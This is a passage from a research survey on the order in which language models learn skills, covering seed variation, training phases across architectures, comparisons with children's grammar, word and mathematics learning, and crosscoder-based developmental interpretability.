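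A modified version of the method might still be useful for forecasting. A model that gets 5% of the answers right provides some activations to average, and researchers could use an older model to find which tasks resemble each other. A proper test would freeze the vectors at an early checkpoint and use them to predict scores at later ones.

### Ten seeds of the same model

Liu and colleagues studied one training run of each model, so we can't tell from their correlations how much of the disagreement is due to chance. Measuring that requires several runs that differ only in their seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) published nine new runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, in addition to the original runs. The seed changed both the starting parameters and the order of the training text.

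At every size, scores on multiple-choice tests began to improve around step 1,000, and most of the runs at a given size followed similar curves. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech and sentiment, also improved rapidly between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The runs agreed less on individual answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance and 1 means two runs always choose the same answer), peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the models may all have been making the same poor default choices, and then settled at about 0.5. Runs with the same score can therefore get different questions right. This fits the large differences between seeds that Baherwani and colleagues found when they used a single prompt to determine when models learned to copy.

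van der Wal and colleagues also looked for stages in the parameters themselves. They calculated summary statistics for each checkpoint, such as the overall size of the parameters, and fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assigns each checkpoint to one of a small number of states. With five states, nearly all the runs passed through them in a fixed sequence. The timing was consistent in the four smaller sizes. At 160 million parameters, for instance, the second transition came at about step 18,000, give or take 800 steps. At 410 million it came at about step 35,000, give or take 24,000, even without the two most unusual runs.

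Those two runs, with seeds 3 and 4, had sudden increases in loss and finished with unusually low scores. They had entered one of the states too early and never moved on to the next one in the usual sequence. In retrospect, this was visible in the parameters long before their test scores fell.

It was much harder to use that warning during a run. The researchers counted how many checkpoints each 410-million-parameter run spent in each state and used the counts to predict its final score. With complete runs, the counts explained 99% of the variation, but a close fit is easy to get with five counts and only ten runs, two of them far from the rest. It is more encouraging that states defined on most of the smaller models worked almost as well. With only part of a run, predictions became reliable only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

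The experiment also does not show how much the order of skills varies between seeds, because van der Wal and colleagues did not rank narrow skills by emergence time in each run. If someone tested all ten seeds on the 91 tasks and found a typical correlation of 0.85 between their skill orders, chance would explain much of the gap between 0.81 and 1 in the comparison of different models. If the seeds agreed almost perfectly, the gap would reflect differences in size, data and design.

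### The same phases in other architectures

All the models compared so far in this section are transformers. A shared order might come from that design or from the task of predicting text. The task could produce one because a model can reduce its error by learning which words are common, and then which words tend to follow which, before it learns grammar or facts.

Chang and colleagues saw this in five runs of a transformer with 124 million parameters. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their passages contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, they generally produced coherent sentences. From step 1,000 on, the correlation between any two runs' predictions was above 0.95. It was highest when the models were mostly predicting common words, dipped as they began to use more of the context, and then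 rose again.

The researchers compared the models with n-gram statistics, which give the probability of a word based on the n − 1 words before it. A 1-gram probability is therefore just how common the word is. The models' predictions came closest to the 1-gram statistics first, then to the 2-gram through 5-gram statistics in order. Chang and colleagues argue that some capabilities depend on others that the model learns first, though they did not intervene to test this.

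In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) extended the comparison to 1,418 checkpoints, including some from Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and from two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which process text without the attention used in transformers. At each checkpoint, they tried to explain the probability the model gave to each word from three quantities: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it.

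Every model went through the same three phases. At first, word frequency and similarity of meaning quickly became strong influences. Then the influence of frequency fell and that of 5-gram probability rose. Finally, both began to level off. This happened with two different sets of training text. When the researchers trained small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, the correlation between any two models' predictions was at least 0.93 from step 80 on.

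This is good evidence that the earliest phases come from the task of predicting text and not from the transformer design. We can't infer much from it about later skills, because the Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, whereas Liu and colleagues followed many of their skills over a trillion tokens. The three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions early in training, but only a little over half for the largest models later on. Michaelov and colleagues point out that the larger models also start to do better on standard tests at this later stage.

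Larger Pythia models generally reached each phase before smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models trained on other text, the smaller model reached the phases first.

### Changing what a model reads first

If the order of learning depended on the order of the training text, rearranging the text should change the order of learning. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens in four orders. One order was random, and the other three sorted the text by the age at which people typically learn its words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of its verbs. They also trained models with a billion parameters on the random and verb-variety orders.

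Sorting drastically changed which text the models were trained on at each stage. Under the word-frequency order, for example, much of the computer code came early, many medical abstracts came in the middle, and much of the general web text came late. Yet in a hidden Markov model fitted to all the runs, every run went through the same sequence of states. The order of the text mainly changed how long a run spent in each state.

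The direction of sorting still affected performance. Small models that read text with less varied verbs first were more accurate than those trained in random order, and reversing the order removed much of this advantage.

These states come from 14 statistics of the parameters, such as their overall size, not from skills. Some of these statistics may change in much the same way whatever text the model is trained on, so two models could pass through the same states even if one learned to complete code before medical terms and the other did the opposite. The result therefore doesn't show that models would learn skills in the same order after such a rearrangement.

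Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, measured skills directly. They first trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.6 billion tokens of formal logic. Each example gave the model premises, a conclusion and the steps so far, and the model had to produce the next step of the derivation. They then replaced the parts of the network specific to the logical symbols and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, they trained one model on ordinary text alone, one on matching nested brackets before text, and one on simple algorithms such as sorting before text.

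The study used tasks from Liu and colleagues and kept the 17 on which at least one model reached 80%. This removes most of the impossible tasks that could inflate the correlations. Each comparison covers 10 to 15 skills, presumably those that emerged in both models.

| Models compared | Rank correlation | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only and logic first | 0.801 | 14 |
| Ordinary text only and brackets first | 0.800 | 14 |
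| Ordinary text only and algorithms first | 0.768 | 10 |
| Brackets first and algorithms first | 0.768 | 11 |
| Brackets first and logic first | 0.557 | 15 |
| Algorithms first and logic first | 0.904 | 13 |

The average is 0.77. If the comparisons do leave out skills that one of the models never learned, this is better evidence of a shared order than the 0.81 for a larger set of tasks, because it can't be explained by unlearned skills tying at the end of the order. But all four models had the same design and were trained on the same web text, so their orders are probably more alike than those of models from different makers.

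The samples are also small. With 15 skills, a correlation of 0.557 is compatible with a true value anywhere from near zero to above 0.8. One of the 17 tests has a single question, and two others have six each. Cheng and colleagues completed only one full run of each kind, so we can't tell whether starting with brackets instead of logic changed the order or whether a different seed alone would have changed it.

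The effect on timing was clearer. The model that started with logic reached an average of 80% on the 17 tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than the model without any preparation. It finished at 87.4%, while the other finished at 77.3% and must have fallen back below 80% after reaching it. A developer could have used the order of skills in the ordinary run as a fair guide to the order in the logic-trained one. A forecast that also used the ordinary run's timing would have placed the 80% average more than a third of a training run too late.

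## Grammar, words and school mathematics: models compared with children

Most of the comparisons with people so far have relied on common knowledge about beginners, the history of chess openings, or children's general tendency to learn broad categories before narrow ones. Language allows a closer comparison because linguists and psychologists have recorded the words and sentence types children produce at different ages, and researchers can test a model on the same words and similar sentences at every checkpoint.

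### Three stages of grammar

Researchers often test a model's grammar by checking whether it gives the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability, as Muckatira and colleagues did. Random guessing would score 50%.

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 model, each with a different seed, and tested them every 100 steps on 96 sets of such pairs. They call each set a probe, but it scores the model's choices and does not read its activations. All 48 models finished above chance on 64 of the sets. For each model, the researchers ranked these 64 sets by the step at which the model reached 90% of its final accuracy on them. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.743. Two models that agreed only on which half of the sets came early would have a correlation of about 0.75, so the shared order is real but coarse.

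The data on children came from an earlier study by Friedmann, Belletti and Rizzi, who recorded 54 Hebrew-speaking children between 18 months and almost six years old. They noted which of 11 sentence structures each child used and grouped the structures into three stages. Evanson and colleagues chose the structure from each stage that best matched a test they could give the models.

| Stage | What the children produced | What the models had to get right |
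|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences with a subject and then a verb | Agreement between subject and verb in a simple sentence |
| 2 | Questions with words such as "what" | The same agreement in a question |
| 3 | Relative clauses ("the boy that I saw") | The same agreement across a relative clause |

With a threshold of 55% accuracy, 46 of the 48 models learned the three skills in the children's order.

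This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Three skills can come in six orders, so a random order would match the children's one time in six. Evanson and colleagues multiply this chance across the 46 matching models and get a probability of about 10⁻³⁶. But all the models have the same design and training text, and tend to learn in similar orders. If they share one order for reasons unrelated to children, that order still has a one-in-six chance of matching the children's. Comparing more skills would lower that chance, but training more models with different seeds would not.

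The order also depends on the choice of threshold. Evanson and colleagues used a relative threshold to compare seeds and an absolute one to compare models with children. Under the relative threshold, a test of agreement in simple sentences, which represents the children's first stage, was among the last that the models passed, while a test of long-distance questions, which should be much harder, was among the first. They offer much the same explanation as Liu and colleagues, that a weak model can pass a relative threshold by chance.

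The children and models were also tested differently. The models chose between two sentences, while the children got credit for a structure if they used it at least once in a sample of about 151 utterances. A child who used relative clauses once in every 300 utterances on average would produce none in about 60% of such samples. Some structures may therefore seem to be learned late partly because children rarely need them.

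The third stage has a more serious problem. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", both "cat" and "lady" are singular, so a model can choose "is" by looking at the nearest noun instead of the subject. When Evanson and colleagues looked separately at sentences in which the two nouns differed in number, the models did no better than chance at stage three and barely reached chance at stage two. Their overall scores had passed 55% because the shortcut works on the other sentences. A larger GPT-2 model, trained on far more text, scored above 75% on the difficult sentences, so the rule is learnable. But the 48 small models hadn't learned it, so the match at stage three compares children's use of relative clauses with the models' use of a shortcut.

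### Gradual or abrupt

Evanson and colleagues divided the 64 skills into early, middle and late groups, and found that 95% of the tests were already improving within the first 300 steps. The late skills improved more slowly, but they started improving before the model had mastered the early ones. If a model needed to master simple sentences before it could start on questions, we would expect its accuracy on questions to stay flat until then. An order of this kind is therefore no evidence that one skill is a prerequisite for another.

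Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different measure. They studied when a GPT-2 model begins to treat two kinds of verb differently. After "gave the book to the", for instance, we expect a recipient, such as "public" or "family". After "went to the", we expect a place, such as "airport". The researchers averaged the model's next-word probabilities over many sentences with each verb and compared the results using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

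D = ½ Σ A(x) log₂(A(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ B(x) log₂(B(x)/M(x)),

where A(x) and B(x) are the probabilities of word x after the two verbs and M(x) is their average. D is 0 if the model makes the same predictions after both verbs and 1 if the predictions don't overlap at all. If the model expects "family" 80% of the time and "airport" 20% of the time after one verb, and the reverse after the other, D is about 0.28.

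For each distinction, D stayed near zero and then rose abruptly. Within the first 100 steps, the model began to separate verbs that take an object from those that don't. After step 100, it began to separate verb classes such as giving and going, and at around step 1,000 or later it began to recognise relative clauses. The order was the same in three runs with different seeds. Jian and Manning point out that it fits theories in which children need simpler structures before they can learn complex ones.

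The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. Any early bias can affect scores on an agreement test. Evanson and colleagues' models, for example, favoured plural verbs from the start of training, which raised accuracy on some sentences and lowered it on others. The divergence measure changes only when the model begins to distinguish the two cases, so it dates the start of learning more reliably, but it doesn't show whether the model's new predictions are correct.

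Jian and Manning were mainly interested in a debate over whether children first memorise how people use individual words and gradually generalise, or learn abstract patterns early and apply them to many words at once. The model's behaviour was closer to the second view. It distinguished verbs of giving from verbs of motion 50 training steps before it distinguished individual verbs within either class. For the other pair of classes, it learned both kinds of distinction at the same time. A control that only counted which words occurred near each verb learned the peculiarities of individual verbs first.

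A model can therefore learn a new structure for a whole group of words at once, though not necessarily for the whole language. The typical verb in the "speak with" class began to show the effect of a relative clause at step 950, and the typical verb of giving at step 1,900. Relative clauses had no single emergence time in this model, so a forecast would have to specify which verbs it covered. Jian and Manning also say the order might come from how common each structure is, which they did not control for.

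### Grammar across designs and languages

A shared order is more useful for forecasting if it holds for more than one model design and training text. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, using BLiMP, a set of 67 grammar tests that includes most of those used in the 48-model study. Each test has 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell".

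The researchers listed a model's 67 scores at each checkpoint and correlated the lists from different models, rather than finding an emergence time for each skill. Four small GPT-2 models with different seeds had very similar lists after about 10,000 steps. A larger GPT-2 model learned at a different rate, but its list had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the small models when compared at points where both predicted text equally well. Changing the training text, for example from Wikipedia and books to film subtitles, affected the lists more than changing the seed, but this effect shrank as training went on.

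These correlations may be high partly because a few tests have extreme scores. A program that uses only word frequency scores 100% on seven of the 67 tests and 0% on eight. Suppose two models both score 100% on ten tests and 0% on three, and their scores on the other 54 vary independently by about 10 points around 60%. Their scores would still have a correlation of about 0.83, entirely because of the 13 extreme tests.

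Choshen and colleagues also compared the small model throughout its training with a single checkpoint of the larger model. The correlation peaked when the two had about the same average score, which is harder to explain if only a fixed set of extreme tests mattered. The researchers conclude that learning is roughly one-dimensional, meaning that a model's average score is enough to predict which kinds of grammar it has learned. This did not hold for models based only on 5-gram statistics.

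On some tests, the model did well at first and then got worse. One test can be solved by always preferring "she" or "he" to "herself" or "himself", and the model does this early in training, when it follows simple word statistics. As it learns more about context, it stops doing this and its score falls. If we dated this skill by the first checkpoint above some threshold, we would wrongly conclude that the model had learned the grammar by then.

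Choshen and colleagues correlated the small GPT-2's scores with those of adults who had taken the same tests. The correlation rose during training but levelled off below 0.5, and the model resembled people less than it resembled any finished neural model in the comparison. Adults get about 96% of the BLiMP pairs right, so the differences between their scores are small and probably noisy, which limits how high the correlation could go. The comparison also reflects what adults find difficult rather than what children learn late.

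Rossi, Formichi and colleagues (2025), in *Acquisition in Babies and Machines*, also compared models with children's stages, but used Italian models and many more structures. They wrote 8,900 sentences of 17 types and assigned each type to a stage using two theories of how children learn syntax. The first, called Growing Trees, comes from the research on Hebrew-speaking children. Under this theory, the lower parts of a sentence's structure become available before the upper parts, in three main stages. The rival theory has only two stages and predicts that children produce basic questions from the beginning.

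The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the words in a sentence. The averages for the three Growing Trees stages were as follows:

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeTS-3M (trained on speech to children) | 33.8 | 61.6 | 65.1 |
| ita-baseline-small | 37.3 | 48.4 | 55.2 |
| GePpeTto | 40.6 | 50.5 | 56.5 |
| Minerva (7 billion parameters) | 32.3 | 41.4 | 48.5 |

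Perplexity rose with the stage in all four models. After allowing for sentence length, the three-stage grouping helped to predict perplexity, but the two-stage grouping did not. But there were clear exceptions. Children produce "why" questions late, yet their perplexity was low in all the models, at about 30. Sentences with a subject, verb and object belong to the first stage but had a perplexity of about 52.

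This mostly compares finished models, since Rossi and colleagues followed only NeTS-3M through training. Perplexity also isn't a test of grammar. All the sentences are correct, and a correct sentence can have high perplexity because it is rare, or because it is a question presented without the conversation that would normally lead to it. Children may produce rare sentence types late, and models may assign them low probability, even if neither has difficulty with their structure.

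### First words

The evidence on words is more extensive, and models differ from children much more. In many studies, parents have marked the words their child says on a standard checklist, and researchers define a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half of children say it. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen looked for the equivalent in language models. They trained four models with different designs, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, and tested them on 611 words from the checklist at about 200 points in training.

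At each point, they measured a word's average surprisal, −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gives the word in places where it occurs. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model ever reached for that word, so the threshold differed from word to word.

The words at the two extremes had little in common with children's.

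| | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Among the first | a, and, he, of, the, to, you | baby, ball, daddy, dog, moo, shoe, yum |
| Among the last | crayon, giraffe, kitty, pancake, yum, zebra | basement, beside, each, if, which, would |

A word's frequency in the training text explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when models learned it. For children, a word's frequency in the speech addressed to them explained about 1%. Frequency does matter to children once other properties of a word are taken into account, but they learn some very common words, such as "if", late. Concreteness and type of word matter more to children, who tend to learn concrete words and nouns early. Concreteness had no significant effect in any of the models. Other things being equal, the models learned longer words earlier, whereas children learned shorter ones earlier. Apart from the effect of frequency,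 the one clear similarity was that children and most of the models were slower to learn words that tend to appear in long sentences.

Part of the frequency effect in models comes from counting a word as learned once its surprisal falls halfway from random guessing to the model's best result. For the word "for", one model's surprisal was 14.9 bits with random guessing and 4.4 bits at best, so the halfway point is 9.65 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 800. "For" is more common than that in ordinary English, so a model that predicted each word from its overall frequency alone would already count as having learned it. With a rare word such as "lollipop", relying on frequency alone made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

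Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, therefore tried nine measures. Some test whether a model avoids a word where it doesn't belong, and others compare its probabilities with those of a much larger model. They counted each word as learned when its curve settled. Word frequency still explained 61% of the variation in when words were learned on Chang and Bergen's measure, but as little as 1% on one of the others. The models' order of learning did not closely match children's on any of the nine measures. Across 305 words and three training sets, no correlation with children's ages of acquisition was stronger than 0.31, whether positive or negative.

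Most of the nine measures also agreed poorly with each other. The order in which a model learns words therefore depends on what we count as knowing a word. The measures that frequency predicted least well were often the ones whose curves did not settle, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

The models may have differed from children because of their training text. Chang and Bergen's contained 852 million tokens from books and Wikipedia, while a child hears roughly 19 million words in four years. Ficarra and colleagues trained some models on 29 million tokens of speech to children, but these were no closer to children than models trained on a larger mixture. Because the two sets differed in size as well as content, we can't tell whether more speech of this kind would have made the models more like children.

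Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained small models on transcripts of recordings from children's homes. They found that the order in which the models learned words did not improve predictions of when children learn the same words, beyond what frequency, concreteness and type of word already predict. They measured improvement with the Akaike information criterion, which falls when a prediction fits better but rises with each added predictor. They had decided in advance to count a fall of more than 2 as an improvement, but the criterion rose by 0.66.

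They also tried to predict which words a particular child could say, using models trained on language from that child's own household. The models improved the predictions a little, but a count of how often each word occurred improved them slightly more. After allowing for those counts, the models made the predictions worse.

These results come from models that learn from text alone. A toddler sees a ball, wants it and gets it by asking, which could explain why children learn concrete nouns so early. Chang and Bergen suggest that models trained on images or interaction might learn words in a more human order.

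### A difference in pace

Even if a model learned words in the same order as children, it might not learn them at a similar pace. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed repeated checklists for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He treats each word as having a fixed difficulty δ and each child as having an ability θ that grows with age t:

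θ = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H.

Here ξ is the child's basic efficiency, H is the number of waking hours in which the child can hear speech, and a₀ is a reference age. A child has a 50% chance of saying a word when θ equals δ. Every hour of speech counts equally if κ is 1, and later hours count for more if κ is greater than 1.

The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If two words differ in difficulty by 3 and a child learns the easier one at 18 months, the child would learn the harder one at 18 × e^(3/κ) months. That is about 24 months with κ = 10.6, but about 30 years with κ = 1.

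Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a child hears by the age of three, and estimated the same quantity from how quickly the models learned individual words. The estimate was close to 1. Training separate models on larger and larger amounts of text gave the same result, so the repeated passes through the data in the first experiment don't explain it.

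Children may speed up because their memory and processing improve, or because the words they know help them work out new ones. Frank's evidence comes from fitting a formula to parents' reports, which he notes also reflect children's growing ability to speak. A child might understand a word for months before being able to say it. The models had no such delay, so children and models may differ less in how they learn than they appear to in the figures.

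In Frank's formula, κ affects the time between learning one word and the next but not the order, because every learner learns the words in order of difficulty. Two learners could therefore learn the same words in the same order, with one taking months to get from one word to the next and the other taking decades.

### School mathematics

School mathematics offers a longer sequence than the three stages of grammar. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to generate problems for 44 skills from the Common Core, a curriculum that most American states use from kindergarten (age five) to eighth grade (age 13 or 14). The skills range from comparing two numbers between 1 and 10 in kindergarten to solving pairs of simultaneous equations in eighth grade. GPT-4 turned the problems into word problems and translated those back as a check. The researchers then tested checkpoints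 of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 23 language models that had finished training.

| School grade | K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of finished models | 87% | 91% | 89% | 87% | 70% | 59% | 78% | 57% | 38% |

The models generally did worse on problems from higher grades, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 between grade level and difficulty. The main exception was sixth grade, where they did better than in fourth or fifth. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones had little room to improve in the lower grades. GPT-4o scored 98% on kindergarten problems and 64% on eighth-grade ones.

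A finished model's scores show which skills are hard for it, not when it learned them. Models often learn harder skills later, but a model could also learn a skill early and stay mediocre at it. Averages by grade also hide differences between skills. For example, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet had similar overall scores, but Opus was much better at adding and subtracting fractions.

The school order is also a committee's decision about when schools should teach each skill, not a record of how children learn. The committee put problems with small numbers and few steps first, which almost any learner would find easier. For example, first-grade addition and subtraction is limited to numbers up to 20. The 44 skills are a fifth of the curriculum up to eighth grade, and were chosen because a program could generate the problems and check the answers. They leave out skills that require explaining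 a pattern or interpreting a diagram, where models and children might differ more.

### What infants know and models may not

In all the comparisons so far, skills that people develop early have been fairly easy for models to learn, apart from the names of animals and toys. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024), Li, Gao and colleagues looked for exceptions to this pattern in core knowledge, the basic understanding of objects, space and other people that some psychologists believe infants are born with or acquire very early. An example is object permanence, the knowledge that a thing continues to exist when it is out of sight.

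The researchers wrote 1,503 questions about images and videos, covering 12 abilities, and arranged the abilities by the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of child development. Object permanence belongs to infancy. Conservation, the knowledge that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount of water, comes in middle childhood. Working out how a mechanism will move belongs to the last stage. They gave the questions to 230 models that accept both images and text.

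After correcting for guessing, the models did significantly worse on abilities that develop in infancy than on later ones, on which some models matched or surpassed people. People did well at every stage. Larger models did better on the later abilities, but size helped less, or not at all, on the early ones. A model's score on an advanced ability was unrelated to its scores on the basic abilities that are supposed to support it.

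The study shows that models do not have to learn abilities in the human order. If an advanced ability required a basic one, no model could have the first without the second. Either these models answered the advanced questions in a different way from people, or the questions for infants' abilities also tested something else. Because the study tested finished models, it does not show the order in which they learned anything.

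Both explanations are plausible. Li and colleagues altered some images so that the correct answer changed, and concluded that larger models relied more on shortcuts than on understanding. But their questions are harder than the tests given to infants. Psychologists test object permanence in babies by measuring how long they look at a surprising event. The models had to watch a video of a ball under one of several cups, follow the cups as they moved, and answer a written question. A model that loses track of the cups will fail even if it represents the hidden ball. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

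### What would a match mean?

Evanson and colleagues suggest that their result, if it held more generally, would point to a hierarchy in language that "both machines and humans must climb". The evidence would be that two very different learners learned in the same order. But two learners can share an order for at least three reasons, only one of which concerns how they learn.

Models and children may both learn simple sentences before relative clauses because their input is similar. Simple sentences are more common than relative clauses in both Wikipedia and family conversation, so any learner that picks up common patterns first will start with them. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate frequency from complexity. Researchers could separate the two by training models on text in which relative clauses are as common as simple sentences. If the models still learned simple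 sentences first, frequency could not be the reason.

The tasks may also differ in difficulty for any learner. An equation with two unknowns, for example, takes more steps to solve than a sum. Similarly, children and the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues both learn broad categories before narrow ones because of the structure of the data, and many otherwise different learners would do the same.

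Finally, children and models may learn in a similar way. To show this, researchers would need to find not only a shared order but also the same mistakes, a similar pace, and similar effects when the input changes. For words, Frank's results on pace are evidence against this explanation, as is the minor role word frequency plays in children's learning. For grammar, researchers could in principle compare the models' reliance on the nearest noun with children's errors, but Evanson and colleagues had only records of which structures the children used.

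Jian and Manning draw the more modest conclusion that if a model with no built-in grammatical categories can learn them from text, such learning is possible. Anyone who claims that children must be born with those categories then needs another argument. This conclusion doesn't require models to resemble children in any other way, and it leaves open whether children, who hear much less language, could learn the same categories in the same way.

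Forecasting depends much more on whether models learn things in the same order as each other than on whether they learn them in the same order as children. Word learning is the clearest example. On Chang and Bergen's measure, models learn words in an order almost nothing like the human one, but counting words in the training text could predict most of that order. In the grammar studies, agreement between models was also a better basis for prediction than agreement between models and people.

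The models that Li and colleagues tested failed questions about hidden objects while answering harder questions about machines as well as people did. So a model that can't do what a small child can do isn't necessarily far from doing what an adult expert can do. Developers would be most tempted to use the human order to forecast a skill that no model has yet learned, because they would have no earlier model to guide them.

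## Stages found inside a network without choosing concepts beforehand

Probes and tests can show when a network learned a concept or skill only if someone thought to look for it, as McGrath and colleagues did with chess concepts and Emmy Liu's group did with 91 tasks. The hidden Markov model of van der Wal and colleagues did not require choosing concepts or skills beforehand, but it did not show what the networks were learning in each stage.

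*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a research programme to find such stages and work out what they mean. The programme grew out of a meeting between AI alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, which studies statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Its working hypothesis is that networks acquire much of their internal structure, though not all, in short periods of abrupt change called phase transitions, and that this makes them a good basis for organising research. One of its two main examples was the sudden formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it.

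According to Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, the field's aims include predicting when dangerous capabilities will emerge and intervening early to prevent deceptive behaviour. Abrupt changes matter most for this purpose, because a gradual change gives observers time to see how a model is developing.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

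A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature is a direction in activation space. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so they don't have to name the concepts first. But dictionaries fitted separately to two checkpoints are hard to compare, because feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in the other.

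A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, ran the same text through 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model and combined the activations into a single list of feature strengths, f(x). From this shared list, the crosscoder reconstructs the activations of each checkpoint c:

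âc(x) = Dc f(x) + bc.

Column i of the matrix Dc is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. The fitting procedure penalises long columns, so a feature's column shrinks towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature is absent. The column's length therefore measures how strongly the feature is present, and can be plotted against training time to give a curve for each feature. To check this, the researchers trained probes to detect when each feature was active. The probes made more errors where the column was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87.

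Most features in the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models fell into two groups. Some existed in the random network before training, weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then faded. The others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Most features also turned almost at right angles to their earlier direction around step 1,000, though the earlier direction may mean little for a feature that was barely present before then. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually, which is evidence against treating every new feature as a phase transition.

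The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of the new features have formed. Ge and colleagues found that the models' predictions approached 1-gram and 2-gram statistics during this period, much as Chang and colleagues had seen. They propose that a model first learns these statistics and only then begins to build features. The turning point appeared at about the same step in two more Pythia runs with different seeds and in a GPT-2 model. The step is approximate because of the gaps between Pythia's checkpoints.

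The order in which features form after the turning point is much looser. The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. Three types of feature in the larger model showed a clearer order. Features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a sequence repeats, and features that respond to a whole context mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers did not report whether individual features formed in the same order with different seeds, so the order may be less stable than the turning point.

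### Which features the model uses

To test whether a model uses its features, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. They estimated each feature's contribution as

(f(x) − f(x′)) × ∂m/∂f,

where x′ is the sentence with the number of the subject switched, and m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. They then removed the features with the highest contributions, or removed everything else. A few tens of features were enough to destroy or restore the model's performance, while random features had far less effect. On a harder task, in which the model had to work out which of two named people received something, keeping only the top features did not restore performance.

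Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Three features were each the largest contributor at different points in training, so a model can keep a skill while changing how it performs that skill.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, made this kind of change their main subject. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to two or three checkpoints at a time from billion-parameter models, choosing checkpoints around which accuracy or activations had changed markedly. For each feature, they estimated the effect E on the model's preference for the correct verb if they set the feature to zero. They then calculated how much of the feature's total effect fell at each checkpoint:

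share at checkpoint c = |Ec| / (|E1| + |E2| + |E3|).

| What the feature responds to (Pythia, 1 billion parameters) | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
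| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then levelled off. The features behind it kept changing, as detectors of grammatical classes replaced detectors of particular word pieces. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared between several languages replaced some single-language features, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features than the European languages did.

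Bayazit and colleagues estimated most of these effects from gradients instead of removing each feature, and they acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee a causal relationship. They also labelled features by hand, which is partly subjective. Because they ranked features by their effect on a task chosen in advance, their list covers only features that matter for subject-verb agreement.

Crosscoders can detect a stage only after it has happened, because they need activations from every checkpoint they compare. A developer could fit a new crosscoder periodically during a run. Bayazit and colleagues put the compute required at roughly 12 GPU-hours for three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model. Someone could then read the examples that activate the crosscoder's features to learn which concepts had recently formed, but not which would form next.

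### The shape of the loss landscape

Another approach examines a network's parameters instead of its activations. Each possible setting of the parameters is a point on the loss landscape, and the height at that point is the loss. The landscape is degenerate where some parameters can change without changing the loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how degenerate it is at a given point.

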